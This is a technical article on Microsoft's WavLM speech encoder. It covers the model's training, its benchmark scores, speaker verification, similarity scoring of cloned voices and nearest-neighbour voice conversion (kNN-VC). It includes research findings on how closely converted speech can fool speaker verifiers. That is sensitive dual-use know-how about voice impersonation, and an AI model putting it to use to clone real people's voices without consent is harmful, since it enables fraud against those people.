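# WavLM: Microsoft's open speech model and its use in voice cloning

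## How WavLM was trained

WavLM is a speech encoder, a neural network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) for other programs to use. Nineteen researchers at Microsoft and three Chinese universities built it. They posted their paper, *WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), in October 2021, and an IEEE signal-processing journal published the final version the next year. WavLM produces no speech itself, but it matters for voice cloning (producing speech in a particular person's voice) because its vectors carry information about both the words spoken and who is speaking. One way to clone a voice is voice conversion, in which a program needs some information about both the words and the speaker to change the voice in a recording to another person's while keeping the words.

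Building one encoder for all speech tasks was hard because the tasks need different information from a recording. Transcription works best when the vectors for the word "seven" are similar whoever says it, so a network that learns to transcribe tends to discard information about the speaker. Researchers usually score transcription by word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Speaker verification, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, works best when the vectors reflect the voice and not the words. Researchers usually score it by equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false accept and false reject rates are equal. Diarization, working out who spoke when in a conversation, also has to handle people talking over one another.

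Labelled recordings for most of these tasks are scarce. Self-supervised learning avoids the need for them by training a network on targets that a program computes from unlabelled recordings. By 2021 this worked well for transcription but less well for other tasks. Chen and colleagues found that using HuBERT, then a leading self-supervised encoder, in a system for separating overlapping voices was only marginally better than training the system from scratch. They attributed this to training methods that did too little to make the network tell speakers apart, and to training recordings that had only one speaker each. WavLM is a version of HuBERT with changes meant to fix both problems.

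### Masked prediction in HuBERT

Both encoders begin with the same seven convolutional layers, which slide short filters along a sound wave sampled 16,000 times a second. The layers' strides of 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 multiply to 320 samples, so they output one vector, called a frame, for every 20 milliseconds of sound, or 50 a second. Each frame draws on about 25 milliseconds of sound, so neighboring frames overlap slightly. The frames then pass through a Transformer, a network whose layers update each frame with a weighted mix of information from all the others.

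Masked prediction came to speech from text, where a network learns by filling in hidden words. Speech has no ready-made list of units to fill in, and no marks to show where one sound ends and the next begins. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, got round this by computing the units first. The procedure has three steps:

1. A k-means algorithm sorts the frames of the training recordings into a fixed number of clusters, each frame going to the cluster whose centre is nearest. The number of that cluster becomes the frame's pseudo-label.
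2. The training program hides stretches of the input by putting a single learned vector in place of the real frames.
3. The Transformer predicts the pseudo-label of each hidden frame from the frames it can still see, and training adjusts the weights to make the right labels more probable.

For the first round of training, Hsu and colleagues used 100 clusters computed from a standard summary of the sound spectrum. They then clustered the vectors from the trained network's sixth Transformer layer into 500 groups and trained a new network on these better labels.

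Written out, the loss that training reduces is

L = −Σ log p(zₜ | X̃), summed over the masked frames t,

where zₜ is the pseudo-label of frame t and X̃ is the recording with its masked stretches. A label to which the network gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable one adds a lot. The probability itself comes from comparing the network's output for the frame with one learned vector per cluster. The program takes the cosine similarity of each pair, divides it by 0.1, exponentiates, and normalises so that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing by 0.1 makes the comparison sharp, since a lead of 0.1 in similarity multiplies the odds of a label by about 2.7.

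The loss counts only masked frames. If it counted only visible frames, the network could do well by matching each sound to its cluster. Because the sound in a masked frame is hidden, the network has to predict its cluster from context, and so has to learn how speech sounds follow one another. Hsu and colleagues also argued that the clusters need not match real phonemes as long as they are consistent, because the network mostly learns from the patterns in their order.

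The program picks 8% of a recording's frames as starting points and masks ten frames, or 200 milliseconds, beginning at each one. A ten-second recording has 500 frames, which gives 40 starting points. The masked stretches can overlap, so if the starting points fall independently, the program masks around 280 frames, more than half the recording.

### Corrupted input and clean labels

Pseudo-labels of this kind mostly track speech sounds, so predicting them puts little direct pressure on a network to retain information about the speaker's voice. Chen and colleagues kept the labels and changed the input. For some recordings, the training program mixes in another voice or a noise, then masks the result, but the labels still come from the clean original. Where two people overlap, the network has to predict the sounds of the main speaker, which requires working out which voice that is and following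 it. This mismatch between the mixed input and the clean labels pushes the network to represent speakers, even though the training data doesn't identify them.

The program mixes sounds into the recordings one batch at a time, a batch being the group of recordings that the network processes in one training step. It selects each recording for mixing with a probability of 20%, then randomly chooses to add either a second voice from another recording in the batch or a noise from a collection made for noise suppression research. It cuts a piece of random length from the added sound, at most half as long as the main recording, and lays it over the main recording at a random point. The length limit makes it clear who the main speaker is, because that person always has at least half the recording to themselves.

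Loudness varies too. The program draws an energy ratio r in decibels, between −5 and 5 for a second voice and between −5 and 20 for noise. It multiplies the added sound by

√(E₁ / (10^(r/10) × E₂)),

where E₁ is the energy of the main recording and E₂ that of the added one. At r = 5, with equal energies to begin with, the second voice comes in at about 0.56 of its original amplitude. At r = −5 the factor is about 1.78, and the intruder is the louder of the two. Loudness alone is therefore no guide to which voice to follow. Noise can be much fainter than a second voice ever is: at 20 decibels the factor is 0.1.

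Noise plays a small part in WavLM's training scheme, which Chen and colleagues call masked speech denoising and prediction. For the Base+ and Large checkpoints (files of trained weights), they mixed a second voice into about 18% of the recordings and noise into 2%. They added no noise for the Base checkpoint. Mixing is meant to teach the network about speakers, but the second voice overlaps an average of a quarter of the recording, so it is present in only about 4.5% of the audio that Base+ and Large process.

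Chen and colleagues made the training labels for all three WavLM checkpoints by clustering the vectors of HuBERT models. They report that these labels worked slightly better for transcription than labels made from a first-round WavLM, even though that WavLM was a better model than HuBERT. WavLM therefore learned its inventory of speech sounds from HuBERT, and anything it learned beyond HuBERT must come from the mixing, the architecture, or the data.

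### The gated relative position bias

The change to the architecture concerns how a Transformer keeps track of order. In each layer, every frame i has a query vector qᵢ and every frame j a key vector kⱼ, both computed from the frames' current contents. The weight that frame i gives to frame j grows with the match between the two. Left at that, the calculation would take no account of whether j lies 20 milliseconds away or ten seconds away. HuBERT handles order with a convolutional layer at the bottom of the Transformer. WavLM keeps that layer and also adds a term r to the match inside every layer:

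weight of j for i ∝ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + r),

where d is the length of the query vector. The term r starts from a learned number b, which depends only on how far apart the two frames are and which comes first. Two gates then adjust it. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the query of frame i, one by comparing it with a learned vector u and the other with a learned vector w. With g and h for the two gates and s for a learned scale, the formula reduces to

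r = b × [1 + g + (1 − g) × s × h].

The layer multiplies the plain distance term by a factor that depends on what is happening at frame i. If s were 1, the factor would range from 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues use silence as an example. The same gap between two frames means something different when both contain speech than when one falls in a pause. Gating lets the distance term reflect this difference, which a fixed term cannot do.

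The table of distance terms holds 320 entries, half for each direction. Every distance below 80 frames (1.6 seconds) has its own entry. Between 80 and 800 frames (16 seconds), each entry covers a wider range as the distance grows, and all longer distances share the last entry. Because every layer uses the same table, it adds few parameters. HuBERT Base has 94.68 million parameters and WavLM Base has 94.70 million. Chen and colleagues credit the gates mainly with gains on tasks that depend on the words, which leaves the mixing as the main source of the gains on speaker tasks.

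Another adjustment was meant to keep training stable. Large networks usually train with 16-bit numbers, which cannot go much above 65,000. The attention score, which measures how well a query matches a key, can exceed that limit and make training fail. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not change the attention weights, so the program divides each query by 32, computes the scores, subtracts the largest one, and multiplies by 32 again. In principle this gives the same result without producing the large numbers.

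### Data and model sizes

HuBERT learned from audiobooks. Chen and colleagues thought this a weakness, because a volunteer reading aloud in a quiet room sounds little like a meeting or a phone call. For Base+ and Large they put together 94,000 hours of English from three public collections:

- 60,000 hours from Libri-Light, which consists of audiobooks
- 10,000 hours from GigaSpeech, which draws on audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube
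- 24,000 hours from VoxPopuli, recordings of the European Parliament between 2009 and 2020

GigaSpeech contains another 30,000 hours, but the researchers left out recordings with long silences or no speech. VoxPopuli contains over 400,000 hours in 23 languages, and they used only the English recordings. Audiobooks still make up nearly two thirds of the mixture. According to the model card for Microsoft's *WavLM-Large*, the model should perform well only in English.

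Base trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, the same audiobook collection that HuBERT Base used, and it has almost exactly the same number of parameters, so differences between those two models reflect the method. Most of the difference between Base and Base+ comes from the data, although Base+ also trained for longer, on later labels and with some added noise.

| | Base | Base+ | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
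| Training audio | 960 hours | 94,000 hours | 94,000 hours |
| Transformer layers | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Numbers per frame | 768 | 768 | 1,024 |
| Parameters | 94.7 million | 94.7 million | 316.6 million |
| Attention heads, in the paper | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Attention heads, as released | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Training steps | 400,000 | 1 million or 1.2 million | 700,000 |
| Source of labels | HuBERT Base, first round, layer 6 | HuBERT Base, second round, layer 9 | HuBERT Base, second round, layer 9 |

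The paper's main text gives 1 million training steps for Base+, but its appendix gives 1.2 million, and the journal version does not resolve the difference. The table's numbers of attention heads are also unreliable. Attention heads are the equal slices into which a Transformer layer divides its vectors so that it can compute several sets of weights in parallel. The figure of 12 for Large cannot be right, because its vectors have 1,024 dimensions, which do not divide evenly by 12. Microsoft's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the audio library of PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, both give 16 for Large. The PyTorch library gives 12 for Base and Base+. The released files are the better guide for anyone rebuilding the model. The 8 in the table may be left over from HuBERT, whose paper lists the same number for its own Base model.

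Hsu and colleagues trained HuBERT Base on 32 graphics processors. Every 100,000 steps took about nine and a half hours, so the second round of 400,000 steps took about a day and a half. HuBERT Large took 128 processors for the same number of steps. Apart from their deliberate changes, Chen and colleagues kept most of HuBERT's settings, but they trained WavLM Large for 700,000 steps. Training the largest checkpoint was therefore well beyond a hobbyist's means, though using the finished checkpoint takes far less computing power.

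### UniSpeech-SAT and the origin of the mixing

Mixing voices had already appeared in *UniSpeech-SAT* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which was posted two weeks before the WavLM paper and shares eleven of WavLM's nineteen authors. To make HuBERT keep more information about the speaker, *UniSpeech-SAT* makes two additions to its training. One is mixing utterances (single stretches of recorded speech), with the same cap at half the length.

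The other is a contrastive loss, a term that rewards the network for making some pairs of vectors similar and others different. It acts on vectors from a middle layer of the Transformer. The program first replaces these with combinations of entries from a small learned codebook. It then compares the middle-layer vector of each masked frame with codebook versions from the same utterance and from other utterances in the batch. From the cosine similarity c of a pair and a scale κ, it computes the probability that the two belong together as

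exp(c/κ) / (exp(c/κ) + 1).

Training raises this probability for pairs from the same utterance and lowers it for pairs from different utterances. A second term keeps the network from using only a few codebook entries. The total loss combines these terms with HuBERT's masked prediction loss, using a weight to balance the two.

Frames from one utterance share a speaker, whatever the words, so the loss should group each speaker's frames together. This assumes that each utterance has one speaker and that no speaker appears twice in a batch. The researchers believed both were mostly true of their data, given its varied sources. Even when both assumptions hold, frames from one recording also share a microphone and a room, and the network can reduce the loss by picking up on those just as much as on the voice.

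WavLM's mixing rate also comes from the earlier UniSpeech-SAT paper. Chen and colleagues compared rates of 0%, 20% and 50% and chose 20%, because raising it to 50% hardly improved diarization and made transcription slightly worse.

UniSpeech-SAT Base without its contrastive loss and WavLM Base without its gated position bias are almost certainly the same model, HuBERT with utterance mixing. Each appears in its paper's ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component and train again to see what it contributed. The reported scores are identical on all ten tasks that the papers share, including 84.74% accuracy in speaker identification, an EER of 4.61% in verification and a diarization error rate of 4.72%. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match to the second decimal on ten tasks.

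WavLM kept the mixing, dropped the contrastive loss and added the gated bias. Dropping the loss had a small drawback, since the complete UniSpeech-SAT Base did slightly better on all three of those speaker scores. Chen and colleagues probably dropped it for the sake of transcription, the most common of the speech tasks WavLM was meant to handle. They remark in the WavLM paper that UniSpeech-SAT had lost a little transcription accuracy.

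The abstract on Microsoft's model card uses the earlier term, "utterance mixing training strategy", while the journal version refers to denoising. The earlier term is more accurate for Base, which was trained without added noise.

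## Benchmark tests and speaker verification

Most of the evidence on how well these changes worked comes from SUPERB, a benchmark that tests how much useful information an encoder's vectors contain. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, describe its design and compare 33 encoders on its fifteen tasks, which fall into five groups:

- content: recognising phonemes, transcribing audiobooks, transcribing other languages and casual conversation, spotting keywords, and finding a spoken phrase in a set of recordings
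- speakers: identification, verification and diarization
- emotion recognition
- meaning: classifying spoken commands, picking out their details, and translating English into German
- sound generation: voice conversion, separating two voices, and removing noise

### How SUPERB scores an encoder

The encoder's weights stay frozen throughout. For each task, researchers train a small network that takes the encoder's vectors as input. Different layers of an encoder hold different information, so the small network receives a weighted sum of all of them:

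xₜ = Σ aₗ hₗ,ₜ, summed over the layers l,

where hₗ,ₜ is the vector that layer l produces for frame t. The weights aₗ are never negative and add up to one. Training on the task sets them along with the rest of the small network, so each task has its own mixture of layers.

The task networks are simple. The one for speaker identification averages the frames of a recording and applies one linear layer, and the one for diarization has a single recurrent layer. Yang, Chang and colleagues chose this design largely because it needs less hardware. Each task runs on one graphics processor, while retraining a large encoder for a task can take four to eight. They also warn that a different task network can change the ranking of encoders.

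Chen and colleagues computed their own overall score by turning error rates into accuracies, multiplying the phrase-finding score by 100, and averaging the results. WavLM Large scored 74.6 and HuBERT Large 72.2. Both figures match a plain average of nineteen metrics (some tasks have more than one). That average puts percentages, decibels and translation scores on one scale, and treats a measure of spectral distortion as a percentage error.

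About a quarter of the gap in total score between the two models comes from one task, transcribing other languages and casual conversation, where WavLM Large cut the word error rate from 44.08% to 32.27%. The three speaker tasks together account for about a fifth. The scores on individual tasks are therefore more informative for voice cloning than the total.

### What each change contributed

The table gives the overall score, speaker identification accuracy, and three error rates, all in percent except the overall score.

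| | Overall | Identification | Verification EER | Diarization error | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 70.9 | 81.42 | 5.11 | 5.88 | 6.42 |
| WavLM Base | 72.0 | 84.51 | 4.69 | 4.55 | 6.21 |
| WavLM Base without mixing | 71.7 | 84.39 | 4.91 | 6.03 | 6.08 |
| WavLM Base without gates | 71.9 | 84.74 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 6.80 |
| WavLM Base+ | 73.4 | 89.42 | 4.07 | 3.50 | 5.59 |
| HuBERT Large | 72.2 | 90.33 | 5.98 | 5.75 | 3.62 |
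| WavLM Large | 74.6 | 95.49 | 3.77 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

When trained on the same amount of data, WavLM Base scored 1.1 points higher than HuBERT Base. WavLM's advantage in diarization comes entirely from mixing utterances during training. Without mixing, its error rate rises from 4.55% to 6.03%, slightly worse than HuBERT's.

The evidence that mixing helps is weaker for the other speaker tasks. Either the mixing or the gates alone raises identification accuracy by about three points over HuBERT, and combining them adds nothing. In verification, removing the mixing raises the equal error rate only from 4.69% to 4.91%. Yang, Chang and colleagues found that a slightly larger difference between two other encoders on the same test, 5.73% against 5.99%, was not statistically significant. Removing the gates does more harm to transcription, raising the word error rate from 6.21% to 6.80%.

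A later experiment also found that mixing improves diarization, but by a smaller amount. In *SPEAR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their own Base-sized encoder on LibriSpeech with and without WavLM's kind of mixing. Mixing reduced the diarization error from 4.23% to 3.78% and raised identification accuracy from 87.5% to 88.4%. The effect may be smaller because their training labels came from WavLM Large and probably already carried speaker information. When they also mixed the labels, so that the network had to predict both voices instead of only the main one, the diarization error fell to 3.01%.

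The larger data set appears to have helped more than the changes in method. WavLM Base+ scored 1.4 points higher than WavLM Base, though the data was not the only difference between them. Base+ also scored higher overall than HuBERT Large, which has more than three times as many parameters.

Comparing the two Large models does not separate these causes. HuBERT Large learned from 60,000 hours of audiobooks alone, while WavLM Large had more varied recordings, the changes of method and more training steps. HuBERT Large had a higher EER in verification than HuBERT Base (5.98% against 5.11%), despite its larger network and additional audiobooks. This suggests that varied recordings, mixing or both matter for speaker information, but nobody trained a HuBERT Large on WavLM's data to separate the two effects.

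### Voice conversion and the layers

Of SUPERB's fifteen tasks, voice conversion is the closest to cloning, and WavLM Large does not beat HuBERT Large on it. Researchers train a synthesizer on 60 sentences from one target speaker to turn the encoder's vectors into a sound spectrum in that speaker's voice. A second network, called a vocoder, converts the spectrum into audible sound. The researchers then feed in sentences from four speakers who were not in the synthesizer's training data.

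The main measure is mel-cepstral distortion, the distance between the spectrum of the converted speech and that of a real recording of the target speaker, where lower is better. WavLM Large scored 7.30 and HuBERT Large 7.22, behind CoBERT Base at 6.99 and Data2vec Large at 7.02. Chen and colleagues reported a word error rate of 9.0% for both WavLM Large and HuBERT Large, while Yang, Chang and colleagues measured 9.95% for WavLM.

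The design of the task probably explains this. The synthesizer always produces the same target voice, so it needs only the words, and any trace of the original speaker in the vectors interferes. The leading encoders retain less of that information. CoBERT Base identifies 72.66% of speakers, against about 95% for WavLM Large. The result is therefore weak evidence about conversion methods that use the speaker information.

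One remedy is to take the vectors from a single layer. Chen and colleagues inferred what the layers do from the weights the task networks learned. Networks for speaker tasks put most weight on the lower layers in the Base models and on the middle layers in the Large models. Networks for transcription and other content tasks put most weight on the upper layers in both.

Learned weights are weak evidence of which layers suit a task. Yang, Chang and colleagues compared them with the results of training on one layer at a time and found a rank correlation of 0.49 for speaker identification and 0.39 for phoneme recognition. For voice conversion it was −0.69, so layers with larger weights tended to perform worse. The single-layer tests are more direct, and they support the same broad pattern, with middle layers working best for identifying speakers and higher layers for recognising phonemes. WavLM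 Large behaved much like HuBERT Large in these tests. In voice conversion, both had a distortion of 7.06 with their best single layer, which was worse than Data2vec Large's 6.75.

### Speaker verification on VoxCeleb1

SUPERB freezes the encoder and adds only small networks, so its scores understate what a dedicated system can do. Chen and colleagues therefore built a full speaker verifier and tested it on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech with three official lists of recording pairs (original, extended and hard). They used ECAPA-TDNN, a standard network that turns a recording of any length into one vector. The verifier accepts two recordings as coming from the same person if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above a threshold.

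ECAPA-TDNN normally takes filterbank features, which measure the energy in a set of frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues replaced these with a weighted sum of WavLM's layers. They trained the verifier on VoxCeleb2, a separate collection with different speakers, for 20 rounds with WavLM frozen and then for 5 more in which they also trained WavLM.

On the three lists, the EER was 1.080%, 1.200% and 2.127% with filterbank features and 0.617%, 0.662% and 1.318% with WavLM Large. HuBERT Large, a large self-supervised encoder without WavLM's changes, achieved more than half of that improvement, with 0.808%, 0.822% and 1.678%. Extra tuning on longer clips and a calibration step that corrects scores for recording quality lowered WavLM Large's EER to 0.383%, 0.480% and 0.986%. These figures are far below WavLM Large's 3.77% on SUPERB because the verifier had more training data,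 a stronger network and an encoder adjusted to the task.

WavLM also helped with recordings of several speakers. On CALLHOME, a set of telephone conversations, the diarization error was 10.35% with WavLM, compared with 13.31% with filterbank features. On LibriCSS, a test of separating overlapping voices, the word error rate after separation fell from 8.3% to 6.0%.

### WavLM against newer encoders

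WavLM no longer leads on SUPERB. The speech-only Large model in *SPEAR*, similar in size to WavLM Large and trained on essentially the same recordings, beat it on 12 of the 15 tasks. Its speaker verification EER was 3.14%, against 3.77% for WavLM Large, and its diarization error was 2.3%, against 3.24%. The two were almost level in speaker identification accuracy, at 95.55% and 95.49%. The *SPEAR* model did not beat WavLM Large on translation, phrase finding or voice conversion, though a change in the test code makes the voice conversion scores hard to compare. Yang, Yang and colleagues made the new model's training labels from WavLM Large's 21st layer.

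Other recent encoders have not overtaken WavLM on every task. In *GSLM2* (2026), SpidR 2.0 had a lower phoneme error rate than WavLM at the Large size (2.72% against 3.06%), but WavLM did better on most of the comparable tasks. The comparison left out speaker tasks. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026) still describes WavLM as by far the best open model on SUPERB, but the *SPEAR* results contradict this.

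WavLM remains useful for tasks that match its training. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) tested several encoders in a system for following one main speaker through overlapping speech. Adding WavLM lowered the error on the development recordings from 11.44% to 10.55%. It helped more than w2v-BERT 2.0 or the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper, which were trained on 4.5 million and 5 million hours of audio respectively. HuBERT Large made the results worse. WavLM brought no benefit when its weights were not trained with the rest of the model.

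Newer systems have surpassed WavLM in speaker verification. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) reports an EER of 0.18% on the original VoxCeleb1 list, using the same training collection as Chen and colleagues. Adding a second collection and calibration lowered the EER to 0.12%. The encoder has about 580 million parameters and was trained on speech in 143 languages.

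A much smaller network also competes with WavLM. In *ReDimNet2*, Yakovlev and Okhotnikov (2026) trained a verifier with 12.3 million parameters on filterbank features, without a self-supervised encoder. It does better than WavLM's best system on the original list, roughly matches it on the hard list, and is slightly behind on the extended list.

| System | Original | Extended | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
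| Filterbank features with ECAPA-TDNN | 1.080 | 1.200 | 2.127 |
| WavLM Large | 0.617 | 0.662 | 1.318 |
| WavLM Large, extra tuning and calibration | 0.383 | 0.480 | 0.986 |
| ReDimNet2, largest version | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| w2v-BERT 2.0, extra data, tuning and calibration | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Yakovlev and Okhotnikov report higher equal error rates (EERs) for WavLM, at 0.52%, 0.63% and 1.34%, probably because their comparison leaves out score normalisation and calibration. In that comparison, their network has lower EERs than WavLM on all three test lists.

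### Scoring clones with a verifier

A verifier can also judge a cloned voice. The usual speaker similarity score is the cosine similarity between the verifier's vectors a and b for the cloned and real recordings:

similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|).

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The method became popular because it is cheaper and more repeatable than listening tests, whose results vary with the listeners.

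*ClonEval* (Christop, Kuczyński and Kubis, 2025) reports that the developers of two early cloning systems, Microsoft's VALL-E and Meta's Voicebox, used a verifier built on WavLM. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists VALL-E 2, Seed-TTS and CosyVoice among later systems whose developers report scores from this type of verifier.

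*ClonEval* uses this practice in a public benchmark that ranks voice-cloning systems. Each system receives a voice recording and a new text to speak. A WavLM-based verifier compares the generated speech with the original recording, and the system's score is the average over all recordings. Five open systems scored between 0.884 and 0.910 on audiobook speech. On four sets of emotional speech, their scores ranged from 0.539 to 0.854.

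Christop and colleagues take scores above 0.7 as a sign of effective voice cloning. This cutoff means little without knowing how the same verifier scores two real recordings of one person, or recordings of two different people. They also name WavLM Large in one place and a Base+ verifier in another, so it is unclear which they used.

The choice of verifier matters because each one has its own scale. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer*, scored clones from seven systems with three verifiers. Clones from their best system averaged 0.766 with ECAPA-TDNN, 0.944 with a verifier built on WavLM Base+, and 0.866 with Resemblyzer. Scores from different papers can therefore be compared only if they come from the same verifier.

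The ranking also depends on the verifier. Their best system came first with all three verifiers, but IndexTTS2 was second with ECAPA-TDNN and fifth with WavLM. XTTS-v2, which had the highest average in *ClonEval*, came last of the seven with ECAPA-TDNN and fourth with WavLM. A system can therefore rank higher in a benchmark that relies on one verifier because it suits that verifier.

### Agreement with human listeners

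Chen, Dong and colleagues tested whether the verifier with the lowest EER is also the best judge of how similar two voices sound, as developers often assume. They trained verifiers under 35 conditions, combining five model set-ups with seven training losses. Two of the set-ups used WavLM Base+, one with the encoder frozen and one with most of its weights trainable.

The researchers compared each verifier's similarity scores with ratings from VoxSim, a collection in which 13 listeners judged on a six-point scale how alike two speakers sound. They used 16,905 pairs of recordings from different speakers. They left out same-speaker pairs because a crude rule that gives those pairs 1 and all others 0 reaches a rank correlation of 0.715 with the ratings on the full set. Including them would have improved the results of verifiers that could recognise identity, even if they could not grade similarity.

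If better verifiers agreed more with listeners, a lower EER would go with higher agreement, and the correlation between the two would be strongly negative. It was +0.07, which is effectively zero. The loss used in training mattered far more:

| WavLM Base+ verifier | EER | Agreement with listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, AAM-Softmax loss | 1.26% | 0.205 |
| Frozen encoder, angular prototypical loss | 1.42% | 0.455 |
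| Retrained encoder, AAM-Softmax loss | 1.61% | 0.152 |
| Retrained encoder, angular prototypical loss | 1.09% | 0.401 |

AAM-Softmax treats every training speaker as a separate class and forces a margin between the classes. The angular prototypical loss compares a recording with the average of the same speaker's other recordings in the batch, and with the averages of other speakers. With the retrained encoder, the angular prototypical loss gave a lower equal error rate (EER) than AAM-Softmax and more than twice the agreement. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained their original WavLM verifier with AAM-Softmax.

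Chen, Dong and colleagues trace the difference to how many directions a verifier uses to tell speakers apart. They average the vectors for each speaker, find the variances λ of these averages along their principal directions, and compute

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the speakers vary equally along ten directions and no others, d is 10. Across the 35 conditions, the correlation between d and agreement was −0.95. Human judgments of voice similarity seem to depend on only a few dimensions, while AAM-Softmax spreads speakers over many to separate them.

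To test this explanation, they limited the length of an ECAPA-TDNN verifier's vectors. With AM-Softmax, a related loss, cutting the vectors from 192 numbers to 3 raised the verifier's agreement with human judgments from 0.08 to 0.74, but also raised its equal error rate (EER) from 1.62% to about 20%.

The study's main limitation is that it covers only natural voices of different people, not clones. Listeners rated how alike two different people sound, while a clone's similarity score should measure how closely it imitates one particular person. A verifier that is poor at ranking how alike different people sound might still tell a close imitation from a bad one. Most pairs also had only about two ratings, and noisy ratings lower the agreement any verifier could reach. Until a similar study uses clones, a high similarity score is better evidence that a clone would pass a verifier than that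 it would convince a person.

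## Experiments in voice conversion

SUPERB's conversion task needs a new synthesizer for each target voice, so its scores depend on that synthesizer as well as on the encoder. *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors* (Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2023) introduced kNN-VC, a method that doesn't need a separate synthesizer for each voice. It converts speech to any voice by looking up WavLM vectors and averaging them. Because it has no conversion model to train, it is the clearest test of what WavLM's vectors allow.

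### How kNN-VC works

WavLM Large encodes the source recording, which supplies the words, and one or more recordings of the target speaker. All the target's vectors go into one unordered pool, the matching set. For each source vector xₜ, the program finds the four vectors in the pool with the highest cosine similarity to it and replaces xₜ with their mean:

ŷₜ = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄) / 4.

HiFi-GAN, a common type of vocoder, then turns the sequence of means into sound. Baas and colleagues trained only this vocoder, once for all voices, on 100 hours of audiobooks.

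At 50 vectors a second, eight minutes of target speech give a pool of about 24,000 vectors, and five seconds give 250. Matching a ten-second sentence against the larger pool takes 500 × 24,000, or 12 million, comparisons. Even so, the whole conversion ran faster than real time on a consumer graphics card.

The method depends on two properties of the vectors. Vectors for the same speech sound lie close together even when the speakers differ, so the target vectors nearest to an "s" in the source mostly come from the target's own "s" sounds. Each vector also encodes the speaker's voice, so the output, which contains only the target's vectors, sounds like the target.

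Later measurements support both points. *Training-Free Voice Conversion with Factorized Optimal Transport* (Lobashev, Yermekova and Larchenko, 2025) found that only about 100 of the 1,024 numbers in a WavLM vector vary much over time, so these determine which vectors count as close. Matching on the 64 most variable numbers worked as well as matching on all of them, but replacing the remaining numbers with zeros or averages made the reconstructed speech worse. *Universal Speech Content Factorization* (Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well single frames of the same phoneme identify the speaker. The EER was 21.8%, compared with 50% for guessing, so even a fiftieth of a second of speech contains a good deal of information about the voice.

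### Layer 6 and the vocoder

Baas and colleagues first tried layers 22 and 24 of the 24-layer WavLM Large, and an average of its last several layers. These layers are best for recognising phonemes, so they should have given the most accurate matches, but the converted speech reproduced pitch and loudness poorly. Speech converted using layer 6, which is strongly associated with speaker identity, kept the source's intonation and sounded more like the target. They chose layer 6 after preliminary experiments for which they published no scores, but most later work on the method has also used it.

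A vocoder is ordinarily trained on vectors from continuous speech, but in conversion it receives averages of frames from different moments. These do not join smoothly, which causes audible artifacts. Baas and colleagues therefore replaced each frame in the training data with the mean of its nearest neighbours from the same speaker's other recordings, and trained the vocoder to reconstruct the original sound from these "prematched" vectors. This improved both intelligibility and similarity to the target speaker, however much target speech was available.

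### Results with several minutes of target speech

The main experiment used the test-clean part of LibriSpeech, which has 40 speakers with about eight minutes of speech each. Baas and colleagues converted five sentences from every speaker into the voices of the other 39, making 7,800 conversions per system. They transcribed the results with OpenAI's Whisper to measure word error rate (WER). Listeners recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk rated 60 conversions per system.

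The researchers also used a speaker verifier, which has to separate pairs of real recordings of the target speaker from pairs in which one recording is a conversion. A higher equal error rate (EER) is better here, and an EER of 50% would mean that the verifier cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart.

| | WER | Naturalness (of 5) | Listener similarity (of 4) | Verifier EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
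| VQMIVC | 59.46% | 2.70 | 2.09 | 2.22% |
| YourTTS | 11.93% | 3.53 | 2.57 | 25.32% |
| FreeVC | 7.61% | 4.07 | 2.38 | 8.97% |
| kNN-VC | 7.36% | 4.03 | 2.91 | 37.15% |
| Real speech | 5.96% | 4.24 | 3.19 | – |

kNN-VC matched FreeVC, the best of the trained systems, on intelligibility and naturalness, and sounded more like the target. Listeners gave two real recordings of the same person only 3.19 out of 4 for similarity, so kNN-VC closed about two thirds of the gap between FreeVC and real speech.

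The other systems had the same eight minutes of speech, but they may gain little from the extra material because they reduce the target's voice to a single average vector. Tanabu, Nishijima and colleagues (2026) found in *SSL-GMMVC* that giving FreeVC more than ten short reference sentences did not improve its similarity scores.

Two later tests gave broadly similar results. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) tested kNN-VC with 2.7 minutes of target speech. kNN-VC's WER equalled FreeVC's at 5.7%, and its EER was 38.9% against FreeVC's 10.5%. Listeners again found it more similar to the target than FreeVC, but this time less natural. Xinyuan and colleagues, who had no part in developing kNN-VC, compared it with Seed-VC, a more recent trained system. With about eight minutes of target speech, kNN-VC scored 0.666 for speaker similarity and Seed-VC 0.532, as measured by a verifier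 that does not contain WavLM.

### Conversion from a few seconds of speech

Cutting the target speech from eight minutes to five made little difference to kNN-VC, but below about 30 seconds the more complex systems did better. A pool of 250 vectors cannot cover every English speech sound in every context. When none of the vectors is a good match, the program still returns the four nearest and puts a wrong sound into the word.

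Selitskiy and Kocharekar (2025), in *Discrete Optimal Transport and Voice Conversion*, measured word error rates (WERs) from 65% to 127% when each speaker had less than five seconds of speech. The WER can exceed 100% because it counts added words. With more than a minute from each speaker, it was between 21% and 26%. Adding target speech lowered the WER much more than adding source speech, as expected, because kNN-VC converts each source frame separately.

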